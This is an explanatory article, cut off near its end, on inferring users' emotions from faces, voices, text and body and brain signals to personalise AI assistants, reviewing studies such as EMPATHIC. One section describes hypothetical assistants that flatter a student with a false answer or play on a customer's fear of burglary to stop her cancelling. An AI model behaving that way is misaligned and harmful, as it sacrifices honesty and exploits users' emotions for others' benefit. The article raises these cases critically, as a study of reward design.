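# Inferring users' emotions to personalise AI assistants

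## Affect signals, preferences and two ways to use them

Affective computing is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that recognise human emotion, respond to it or imitate it. In her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, Rosalind Picard argued that computers need these abilities to deal with people intelligently. AI assistants are a new application of the field. An assistant here is a program that answers questions in a chat window, talks through a phone or speaker, or controls a home's lights and heating. It can estimate how a user feels from a camera, a microphone, a watch or typed words alone, and use the estimate to personalise its behaviour to what that user wants. It is still an open question how much these estimates help, and what an assistant learns to do when users' good feelings count as success.

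Suppose a woman who has just lost her job asks the assistant on her laptop how long her savings will last. It replies that they will run out in August, and the camera picks up a frown. The frown could have several causes, and each calls for a different response. If she has spotted a mistake in the sum, the assistant should correct it. If the sum is right and the news has upset her, it should keep the figure but phrase the reply more kindly. If she is working out what she could cut, it should stay silent, and if the reply was too long, it should give a shorter one. If the sun is in her eyes, it doesn't need to do anything. The frown alone justifies very little, perhaps rechecking the arithmetic and asking her whether the figure seems wrong.

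Researchers use "affect" to mean a person's emotional state at a given moment, including moods and bodily feelings. A user's frown is an affect signal, a measurable trace from which someone might infer affect. It is also implicit feedback, because she didn't mean it as a rating. The assistant needs to infer her preference, which is what she would choose or rank higher. This takes two inferences, from the frown to a feeling and from the feeling to what she wants, and either can fail.

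### Valence, arousal and what sensors pick up

Psychologists describe much of affect with two numbers. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Arousal is how activated or calm it is, regardless of valence, so terror and delight are both high in arousal, while gloom and contentment are both low. James Russell combined the two in his 1980 circumplex model. *Affective User Interfaces* (Salah and El Ali, 2025) explains the method behind it. Researchers estimate how far apart pairs of emotion words are in meaning, use a statistical technique to place the words on a flat map that preserves those distances, and only then name the axes. The words tend to form a ring. Excitement is in the pleasant, activated quarter and calm is in the pleasant, quiet one. Sadness is opposite excitement, and anger is opposite calm.

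A map of valence and arousal misses some distinctions between emotions. Fear and anger are close together on it, though they call for quite different responses, and some researchers add a third axis, dominance, for how much in control a person feels. Others think emotion needs many more axes. The review *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes theories with as many as 27 dimensions, and a continuing disagreement over whether emotions come in discrete kinds at all. It also describes valence and arousal as perhaps the two dimensions on which the theories agree most, which is a fair reason to use them.

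No sensor measures either number. Each channel yields a physical trace, and the feeling is an inference from it.

| Channel | What the equipment records | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Movements of the facial muscles, on video | Which feeling, if any, lies behind the movement |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses | Whether the speaker is stirred up, and whether pleasantly |
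| Text | Words and punctuation | The writer's feeling, as opposed to the tone she chose |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point and for how long | Attention, and whether interest or alarm holds it |
| Heart rate | Heartbeats and the intervals between them | Arousal, once exercise, caffeine and heat are out of the picture |
| Skin conductance | How easily a weak current crosses the skin, which sweat makes easier | Arousal, and very little about valence |
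| EEG (electroencephalography) | Small voltages at the scalp | Nearly everything about the feeling |

Tone of voice conveys mostly arousal and word choice mostly valence, according to *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026). *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of methods for reading emotion from pulse and skin, calls these bodily signals a direct and involuntary window on emotional states. They are mostly involuntary, but it is harder to accept that they are direct, because climbing stairs raises the pulse as well as a quarrel does. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) also notes that changes in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and sweating, do not reliably tell one category of emotion from another. The channels differ in convenience too. A laptop already has a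 camera and a microphone, whereas brain recording needs heavy filtering and a long set-up, as Salah and El Ali point out.

### The dispute over faces

In their review, Barrett and colleagues mainly test what they call the common view, which is that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial configuration, so that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. For this view to hold, angry people must usually scowl (reliability), and people who scowl must usually be angry (specificity). An assistant with a camera depends chiefly on specificity, because it has to infer the emotion from the expression.

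Barrett and colleagues found weak evidence for reliability. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, people in an emotional episode made the predicted face about 19% of the time on average, and the intensity of the face correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.32. They found hardly any evidence on specificity, because most studies don't report how often a face appears without the emotion. The scattered cases are not encouraging. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, eight produced the eye-wrinkling smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people do scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance, but that the pattern varies too much by person, situation and culture to diagnose an emotion from it. They add that a scowl often communicates something other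 than an emotion.

Defenders of the older view interpret much the same numbers differently. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) counted only studies that had scored complete expressions muscle by muscle, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13, and concluded that no meaningful association exists. The reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), points out that associations in the same analyses are up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both sides can be right, because a link of that size can be a respectable finding about people in general but still a poor basis for inferring why a particular woman frowned at a sentence.

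Other researchers drop the six categories and use large datasets to determine how many kinds of expression there are. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, and used the faces to predict viewers' average reported feelings about each video. Predictions from a single face correlated with the average report at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, while predictions from faces averaged over many viewers correlated at 0.70 and 0.80 respectively. By the paper's formula, averaging the faces of about six American viewers captures half of what averaging a very large crowd's would.

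The study's lead author is affiliated with Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-aware voice software and so has a stake in the results. The participants also had instructions to use their faces expressively, unlike someone alone with a laptop. Even so, the single-face figures are low, and a personal assistant has only one face to go on. It does see that face many times, and Salah and El Ali expect estimates to become more robust as observations accumulate, though this should help more with a person's general mood than with a single expression.

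Agreement among onlookers about what a face means is much easier to find. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports closely similar meanings across cultures for 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression. But what onlookers see in a face may differ from what the person feels, and many of the accuracy figures for machines measure how well they match onlookers' judgments.

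### How accurate the machines are

In November 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published *UEmo-D1*, a wide comparison of current models. They tested general-purpose and specialised models on 41 sets of items, including faces, voices and filmed conversations. For each item, a model picks from a list of options and scores if its choice matches the label in the dataset. On faces, GPT-5.6-Luna matched the label 52.6% of the time and Gemini-3.5-Flash 51.5%, while UEmo-D1, the small specialised model the researchers built, reached 66.8%. On voices, Gemini scored 53.9% and UEmo-D1 72.8%. Given picture, sound and words together, both general models rose to 67.8% and UEmo-D1 to 77.6%. Some of UEmo-D1's lead may reflect its training on other portions of the same data, which could have taught it how those datasets are labelled.

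In large speech collections, the emotion labels usually come from strangers. El-Tawil and colleagues trained speech and text models on podcast clips that listeners had rated, then tested the models against other speakers' reports of their own feelings. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On a set of 273 unscripted monologues, the speech model's arousal predictions scored 0.48 against outside raters' labels and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, most of the models scored about 0.3 against the speakers' labels. The human raters did no better, scoring roughly zero for arousal and 0.3 for valence, so models trained on outside ratings seem to learn the raters' errors too.

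A language model's valence estimates agreed much better with the speaker's own when the monologue touched on something of real personal consequence to the speaker. Agreement was 0.8 for the most significant material, 0.49 for the next level down, and near zero for trivial material. A language model also produced the significance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors, so the exact figures deserve some caution, though the direction makes sense. This matters for assistants because much of what people ask them is of no great personal consequence, which is where the estimates are worst.

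Written words show a similar gap. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 people to submit their own social media posts, 729 in all, and to mark which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Strangers and language models then guessed the emotions. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, the language models scored 0.40, human readers of the author's own age group, sex and race 0.32, and other human readers 0.28. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The tested models' lead over the human readers suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the posts, which do not contain everything their authors felt.

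Results for bodily signals vary widely with the set-up. The best classifier in *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) used a heart trace and skin conductance to sort reactions to film clips into four classes with 53.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing if the classes were equally common. Simple baseline models in *From Stress to Affect* (2026) only had to separate high arousal from low, in people whose data they had never seen, and were 54% to 79% accurate depending on the model and sensors. Singh and colleagues trained models on one kind of dataset and tested them on another, across 19 datasets, and report F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.81. In eight of those datasets, however, the label comes from the task, so mental arithmetic may be labelled stressful whether or not the participant found it so, and the scores partly measure how well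 the models detect the task.

### Feeling, preference and welfare

An assistant that knew exactly how its user felt would still have to work out what she wanted, and also what would be good for her. What is good for a person is usually called their welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. Pleasant feelings are relevant to both preferences and welfare, but they are not the same as either.

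A viewer cries through the last half hour of a sad film. Her face and pulse show distress, but her welfare is hardly at stake. She chose the film to feel this way, would choose it again, and would be furious if the television switched to a comedy.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to explain a scan report that shows a tumour. An honest answer makes him feel dreadful. He probably still wants to know, although some people would rather not, and he will only seek the treatment he needs if he understands the report. His feelings right after the answer are a misleading guide to what he wants and what is good for him, because a soothing falsehood would make him feel better.

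The hard workout is a more awkward case because the runner's preferences conflict. In the morning he asked his coaching app not to let him stop, but twenty minutes in he is miserable and wants to. Holding him to the morning's request is probably better for his long-term health, unless he is grimacing because he has torn a muscle, in which case the app should heed the grimace.

In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two kinds of utility. Decision utility is an option's value as inferred from people's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant the option is to live through, added up moment by moment. If v(t) is valence at moment t, an episode of length T has an experienced utility of ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt. People may choose the workout even if its experienced utility is low. A system that tracks valence through a camera at best measures v(t).

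*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) examined how often people would choose something other than the option they thought would make them happier. It surveyed 2,699 people, drawn from patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative telephone sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Respondents read about pairs of options, such as a job at $80,000 a year that leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep and a job at $140,000 that leaves time for six. In most versions of the survey, each person said which option would make them happier and which they would choose.

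Respondents' choices matched their predictions of which option would make them happier 83% of the time. Expected happiness predicted choice far better than any other single consideration the researchers measured, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn preferences from feelings. But the mismatches were systematic, with money weighing more in choices than in expected happiness in all seven scenarios that offered it. In the job example, 12% of the Denver patients expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while 1% did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. Mismatches were also more common in decisions that students regard as important. Of those who saw a difference in happiness between a career that follows their interests and a more practical one, 35% expected to be happier in the interesting career but chose the practical one. When the choice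 was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers disagreed.

Beyond expected happiness, the factors that best explained people's choices were sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status, none of which shows on a face. The choices were hypothetical, and answering both questions in a row may have nudged people towards consistency, so the 83% figure could overstate the match. The surveys also asked about predicted happiness, whereas a sensor picks up happiness as it occurs. People mispredict their happiness, which adds another gap between what a sensor reads and what a person would choose.

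People's choices don't always show what is best for their welfare either. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the hypothetical example of Norma, who would be happiest if someone else decided to give her all of a sum of money. When she makes the decision herself, she feels responsible and splits the money equally. A planner who copied her choice would give her the outcome she likes less. AI research often overlooks such distinctions. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

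Prolonged interaction with an assistant can change a person's preferences, according to Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. The assistant may then adapt to preferences that it helped to create.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A reward model turns human judgements into a number that a computer can use, by predicting how good a person would judge an output to be. To build one, developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask them to pick the better one, many thousands of times. They then fit a scoring function r so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, it is preferred about 73% of the time. Once fitted, the function can score answers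 that no human has seen. The mathematics would be the same if a smile or a slower pulse replaced the deliberate choice, but the score would mean something different.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces several answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, and it doesn't require the assistant to represent why an answer scored well. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, training will tend to make the assistant produce more of that kind, so small scoring errors can grow into large changes in its usual behaviour.

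### The signal as evidence and the signal as target

An affect signal can be used as evidence or as a target. As evidence, it updates an estimate of what the person wants, and the assistant acts on that estimate. The EMPATHIC experiments made a full inference of this kind, working out the rules of a task from onlookers' faces. As a target, the signal is what training or steering tries to maximise.

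In the earlier example, the user frowns when the assistant tells her that her savings will run out in August. An assistant that treats the frown as evidence slightly lowers its confidence in the answer and rechecks the sum. If the sum is right, it keeps the answer, because a person who wanted the truth would also frown at bad news. An assistant that tries to improve her expression would do better to say October, and a joke or a change of subject may work better still.

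Let a be a possible answer, s the signal, and U(a) how much the user would want that answer if she understood her situation. An assistant that treats the signal as evidence chooses the a that maximises E[U(a) | s], the expected value of U given the signal. An assistant that treats the signal as a target chooses the a that maximises E[s | a], the signal it expects the answer to produce. Suppose half the user's face is numb from a dentist's injection. The first assistant has lost a source of information but, once it knows about the injection, can ignore her face and rely on what else it knows. The second has nothing else to rely on, because it defines success entirely by her expression.

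Emotion readings are useful as evidence only if a model's confidence in them matches its accuracy, and current systems don't yet achieve this. Wu and colleagues compared models' confidence with their accuracy and found an average gap of between 22 and 30 percentage points for three open general-purpose models reading faces. An assistant that assigns 80% probability to anger but is right half the time will revise its view of the user far too readily. Their specialised model gave much better-calibrated probabilities, so the problem looks fixable.

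The two uses are hard to keep separate in practice. A developer may collect smiles as evidence of which answers people prefer, fit a reward model to them, and then train an assistant to maximise the reward model's score. If the reward model has learned little beyond what makes people smile, the assistant is indirectly being trained to make people smile. Whether this happens largely depends on what else the reward model was trained on, such as considered judgements, later regrets or fact checks. Using an affect signal as a target is not always a mistake. Salah and El Ali describe software for what they call digital emotion regulation, which people use to change how they feel. For example, someone who asks for music to calm down before sleep wants a slower pulse, or something very close to it.

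The main worries about using a signal as a target are sycophancy and manipulation. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. Manipulation is influencing people by exploiting a weakness or hiding the purpose of the influence, rather than by giving reasons. Training that maximises a signal can lead to both, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

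Sycophancy and manipulation can occur separately. If a student says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and an assistant agrees because users like agreement, the assistant is being sycophantic, but it exploits no particular weakness and only confirms what the student already believed. Suppose instead that a customer calls a home-security company to cancel her subscription, and the company's assistant detects worry in her voice and talks about burglaries until she gives up and stays. This is manipulation without sycophancy, because the assistant used her fear to pressure her and told her nothing she wanted to hear. The assistant may well have read her emotion accurately, but it used that information for the company's benefit.

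## Learning what people want from their faces: the EMPATHIC experiments

The clearest early test of using an affect signal as evidence of what people want came from robotics. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed people watching a simulated taxi and trained a neural network to infer from their faces which events they wanted to happen. The network had only about 100,000 parameters and learned from 17 people, so its scores are no guide to what a current model could do. The design remains more relevant, because later studies have applied much the same steps to other signals and run into many of the same problems.

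### A hidden reward function

In robotics, the score in reinforcement learning usually comes from a reward function, which a programmer writes to assign a number to each thing that can happen. Cui and colleagues consider a case where nobody has written the function down. The human observer has a reward function, R^H, but the agent (the program or robot that acts) sees only the observer's reactions, such as a short video of their face. Another function, Ξ, gives the probability of each reaction given R^H and what the agent has done so far.

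The agent's goal is to maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward that R^H assigns at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The observer's face is not part of this sum, so a smile matters only as evidence about R^H. By contrast, the smile itself was part of the target in a 2019 system by Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, which Cui and colleagues describe as predicting when people would smile and steering an agent towards those situations.

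In the formal problem, R^H is fixed, but a person's reactions may change. Someone who has watched the taxi hit five parked cars may barely wince at the sixth, though it carries the same penalty as the first.

### Paying people to care

To learn what faces reveal about rewards, the researchers needed examples where they already knew the reward. They couldn't observe a person's R^H directly, so they used money to create a known one.

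Their game, Robotaxi, takes place on an eight-by-eight grid. A yellow bus earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12, paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions, and then gained or lost a dollar for every point. The researchers kept the running total in poker chips to make the losses feel real. They suspected that broken expectations would produce more expressive reactions, so they made the bus choose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and sometimes switch halfway. Participants knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but not that a program would learn from them, so they had no reason to exaggerate their expressions to teach it.

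This was the first of EMPATHIC's two stages. Since a passenger was worth $6 to the person watching, the researchers could label that person's face at that moment +6. Standard software measured the movements of the facial muscles and head, and the network learned to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5, from a short sequence of these measurements. In the second stage, someone watches an agent whose rewards nobody has specified, and the network's output helps to infer them. The network's input does not include the position of the bus or the object it hit, so the network can in principle be used for a different task.

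The design avoids the least reliable step in reading emotion, which is inferring a feeling from a face. The network only has to learn whether scowls tend to follow crashes, not whether a scowl means anger. But the labels are right only if participants cared about a few dollars, and the second stage works only if people react to things they want for other reasons in roughly the way these participants reacted to money.

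### What the faces revealed

The six authors first tried the task themselves. Each watched a recording of every participant beside the game, with coloured masks disguising the objects, and ranked the three kinds of object by how much the participant seemed to want the bus to reach them. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a completely reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. The share of the three object pairs ranked in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

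The authors' mean τ was 0.209, meaning they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best author reached 0.569, or 78%, and one did worse than guessing. Only the best author's score was clearly above chance after correcting for the six tests. So the faces contained usable information, but most observers couldn't reliably extract it, even though the participants had money at stake and little else to look at.

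The network's version of the task is an exercise in updating probabilities. Three objects have six possible rankings, and the program starts by treating all six as equally likely. After each event q and facial reaction x, it updates the probability of each ranking m by

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m).

If the bus hits a green object and the network rates the face that follows as a likely +6, every ranking with green at the top becomes more probable. The rankings were significantly better than guessing on recordings held back from training (p = 0.0024). A version trained without the researchers' hand-made notes on gestures also beat guessing, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207). The held-back recordings showed the same 17 people as the training recordings, so this test didn't show that the network would work on people it hadn't been trained on.

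The live test did use people whose faces were not in the network's training data. The pandemic had closed the laboratory, so the authors recruited ten unpaid friends, who watched the bus from home while the program used their faces to update the probability of each ranking and drove accordingly. The bus finished with a positive score in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the program ended up giving the most probability to rankings that lead to the best driving, but it became confident of them in only three. Because they were unpaid, the friends had less reason to care about passengers and parked cars, which probably made their faces harder to use. The result is encouraging, but the trial was very small and informal.

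For the transfer test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort rubbish, and earned $2 when it recycled a can and lost $1 when it recycled anything else. Cui and colleagues adapted the taxi network to give each moment of video a positivity score. They averaged the scores over each of eight arm movements, then over all the viewers, and ranked the movements by the result. The ranking agreed with the true payoffs at τ = 0.70. That is much higher than the authors' own scores, but it was reached by pooling the reactions of many viewers.

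Cui and colleagues also trained networks to tell from people's faces whether the bus had made the best available move, and how much better or worse its move was than the alternatives. These networks did no better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect a technical cause, because neighbouring moments of video look almost the same but can have different labels. Their network could therefore detect good and bad outcomes as they happened, but not good and bad decisions. An assistant that gives advice would often need to judge the decision itself, since the outcome may be months away.

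### One frown, worked through

Suppose an assistant suggests a restaurant, and the user's past choices imply a 0.6 probability that she likes the idea. Suppose also that she frowns with probability 0.2 at a suggestion she likes and 0.5 at one she dislikes. If she frowns, Bayes' rule gives

P(likes it | frown) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

The assistant should now think it more likely than not that she dislikes the restaurant. But this assumes that she was reacting to the suggestion. Suppose that half of her reactions concern something else, such as an email or a noise outside, and that those include a frown with probability 0.35 whether she likes the restaurant or not. The chance of a frown is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.275 if she likes it and 0.425 if she doesn't, and

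P(likes it | frown) = (0.6 × 0.275) / (0.6 × 0.275 + 0.4 × 0.425) = 0.165 / 0.335 ≈ 0.49.

The frown has lowered the estimate from 0.6 to about even odds, so it makes sense to ask her. A second frown of the same kind would lower it to 0.39, about as low as a single frown would if it were certainly about the restaurant. This assumes that the two frowns have independent causes. If a headache caused both, the second would barely change the estimate.

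The share of irrelevant reactions therefore matters a great deal. EMPATHIC's main experiments kept it unusually low by having participants watch the agent in an isolated room. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks, and that a practical system would also have to infer whether a reaction was related to the agent.

### What the person expected

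A reaction also depends on what someone believed beforehand. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, give a formula for inferring beliefs and desires together. For someone who watches an event without causing it, the formula is

P(B, D | O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, O) × P(R₀ | B, D) × P(B, D).

B is what the person believed would happen, D is what she wanted and O is what happened. R₀ is her expression while she anticipates the outcome, and R₁ her expression once she knows it. The last term is how plausible each combination of belief and desire was to begin with. If she caused the event herself, the formula gains a term for how likely she was to act that way given her beliefs and desires.

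To test whether people reason like this, the researchers wrote a story about Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She may want him alive or dead, and she may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned John's fate, saw Grace's face as she found out, and rated each combination of belief and desire. They correctly inferred her desire but failed to identify her belief in six of the eight versions. Another group, who also saw her face before she found out, rated the correct combination highest in all eight. Separate groups had estimated the terms on the right-hand side of the formula, and its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.95 or above across the experiments.

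The researchers made Grace's expressions by blending posed photographs to fit her beliefs and desires. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people reason from a face, but they don't test how often real faces are this informative. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review, calls this reasoning "reverse appraisal" because it works backwards from an emotion to the evaluation that produced it. Any system that reasons this way also needs a good model of how evaluations produce emotions. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* builds one for the game Split or Steal, in which observers predict players' emotions by first working out their likely motives.

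The expression before an answer can be as useful to an assistant as the one after it. If the woman asking about her savings already looked worried and then frowns at "August", she may have been afraid of that answer. If she looked relaxed, the date is probably news to her, or she thinks it is wrong. EMPATHIC's model does not account for changes in a person's expectations, which Cui and colleagues list among its limitations. *REACT* (2024), which contributes two datasets of people's reactions to robots, reports preliminary evidence that the history of an interaction matters for interpreting those reactions.

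### Delays, smiles and differences between people

Two of the EMPATHIC researchers marked every smile, pout, frown, raised eyebrow, eye-roll, nod and head shake in the recordings, without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, most often by about a second and a half. Across all gestures, reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The early ones are presumably anticipation, since a viewer can see the bus heading for a parked car. Several events may happen within that window of more than six seconds, and the network has to match each reaction to the right one. An automatic search selected settings that used only video from the event onwards, so the final network did not use anticipatory reactions.

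Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. This contradicts the assumption in several earlier systems that every smile signals approval. People also smile when they are frustrated or amused, and they may find it funny when a bus drives into a parked car for the third time. Single gestures did little to distinguish a $1 loss from a $5 one, although facial reactions were better at showing that something bad had happened.

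Results varied between participants too. With a few exceptions, the network did badly on those whom the authors had also found hard to read, which suggests that some people reacted less visibly. The participants were mostly computer science students with an average age of 20, and Cui and colleagues warn that the network may work better for some populations than others. They expect that training it on a particular user would help and might protect groups underrepresented in the original data. They also note that people who know a system is adapting to their reactions may start to fake them.

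### Faces alongside buttons and questionnaires

Shortly before EMPATHIC, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that telling people their facial expressions count makes those expressions easier to read. They used TAMER, a method in which a person trains an agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a program to play a version of Super Mario, and the researchers analysed data from 498 of them. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would help to train the program, although only the keypresses did. Some visitors also competed against family or friends on a leaderboard.

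The researchers then trained a network to tell from two seconds of video whether a keypress was positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction, 73% with the leaderboard and 78% with both, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, the instruction makes people's facial expressions partly deliberate, so they are no longer purely implicit feedback.

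Li and colleagues tested learning from faces only after the sessions, by replaying each one with the network's predictions in place of the visitor's keypresses. In three of the four groups, the program learned only slightly better than it did from random feedback. In the fourth, where the predictions were most accurate, it reached a game score of around 10, compared with around 20 when the replay used the true positive or negative signs. A fairly small gain in accuracy turned almost useless feedback into useful feedback. The network also relied on the keypresses to locate the relevant moments, which a system with only a camera would have to find by itself.

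In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two behaviours they preferred, which neither earlier study did. Their study comes closer to the problem of personalising an assistant. They recorded 194 people by webcam as they played Space Invaders twice with a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner came over to help early, while it still had enemies on its own side of the screen, and in the other it came only after clearing them. Afterwards, 60% of players preferred the late helper, 26% preferred the early one, and 14% had no preference. The researchers paid everyone the same and didn't ask anyone to be expressive.

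They tried to predict each player's preference, first from questionnaires about the two games and then from the questionnaires plus measurements of face, gaze and head movement. For the best type of model, the nonverbal signals raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.56, and adding information about events in the game raised it to 0.60. Two other types gained 0.03 each, and a fourth fell from 0.50 to 0.47. Always predicting the late helper would have scored 0.25.

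Even these gains are a little uncertain. Candon and colleagues report the best result for each kind of input, and they tried many more versions of the input with nonverbal signals than without, so the versions with nonverbal signals had more chances of a lucky score. But they had tuned the models' settings on the questionnaires alone, which put the nonverbal signals at a disadvantage. In the model they examined in detail, the most useful inputs were how much players said they liked the partner's behaviour and how annoying they found it. The study suggests that a camera can add a little to what people say when asked, but it doesn't report how well the camera would do without the questionnaires.

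### Brain signals that register mistakes

If faces are ambiguous, a more direct measure of someone's judgement might work better. When people notice a mistake, an EEG can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. This response is implicit feedback, but it is closer to a judgement than to a feeling. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used it to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. A decoder estimated the probability p that the observer had noticed an error, and the arm earned extra reward in proportion to 1 − p.

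Late in training, the simulated arm trained with EEG feedback succeeded 39% of the time. An arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded at that stage, while one with detailed hand-written rewards succeeded 54% of the time. To imitate live feedback, the researchers replayed EEG from an older dataset of 12 people watching a real robot. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from noisy error signals, but people watching live might respond differently.

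Unlike EMPATHIC's taxi, this arm had the brain signal in its reward, so it was trained partly to optimise the signal itself. A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), varied the signal's weight, α, in the total reward r = r_task + α(0.5 − p). The success rate rose from 22% without the signal to 37% at α = 0.3, then fell to 14% at α = 0.5. At that highest weight, the arm also had the fewest collisions. It had become overcautious, and an observer has few errors to notice when an arm attempts little.

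The exact best weight is uncertain. Results varied widely between runs, and the earlier study, which used a different formula and shorter training, got its best results at 0.7, the highest weight it tried.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. They recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot and two simple games. Their models distinguished good from poor performance with an average F1 of 0.67, which fell to 0.46 when separating three levels. Models trained on other people transferred poorly to a new person, but a small sample of that person's own data raised the two scores by 17% and 41%. This supports the guess in the EMPATHIC paper that training on a person's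 own data would help, at least for brain blood flow.

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, July 2026) used recordings from that dataset to train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference, but adding it to the robot's estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring sped up learning, mainly when the recordings were introduced early in training. The gain shrank when the researchers corrupted the signal, which is good evidence that the signal caused it.

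The labels in both studies, however, came from comparing the robot's or game character's behaviour with near-optimal behaviour, and nobody asked the participants what they thought of it. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming the participants' opinions would match the labels. That is reasonable for a robot fetching a cube, since almost everyone wants it to succeed. It is much less reasonable when the question is whether the robot should move quickly or keep its distance, because people differ on this and an assistant would need to learn each user's preference.

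## Predicting preferred chatbot answers from gaze, mouse movement and brain activity

Chatbot researchers can easily get the labels that the robot studies lacked by showing someone two answers and asking which is better. They can then check whether the person's behaviour while reading would have predicted the choice. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) did this with mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Their dataset, IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), contains 1,336 question-and-answer interactions from 59 people. Such signals are useful mostly because they are plentiful. The researchers cite a figure that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs up or down, whereas anyone who reads a long answer on a computer has to scroll.

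### Recording people as they read

The participants worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They picked topics they wanted to learn about from a list of Wikipedia titles, then calibrated software that uses a webcam to estimate where on the screen a person is looking. Anyone whose calibration accuracy was below 70% could not continue. For each topic, the worker asked at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. The answers came from DeepSeek, GPT, Claude and Llama models. In 695 of the interactions, two models answered side by side, and the worker had to say which answer was better before asking the next question. In the other 641, the worker saw a single answer, scored it from 1 to 5 and compared it with the previous one.

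About ten times a second, the website logged the positions of the mouse and the gaze, and the character of text at each position. The researchers reduced each recording to summary features, such as how far into an answer the worker got, how long they spent on it compared with the other answer, and where in the text they were during each twentieth of the session. They used these features, along with the lengths of the question and answers, to train a random forest to predict which answer the worker had chosen. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions. One pattern it learned was that people who get further into an answer are more likely to prefer it.

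### The size of the gain

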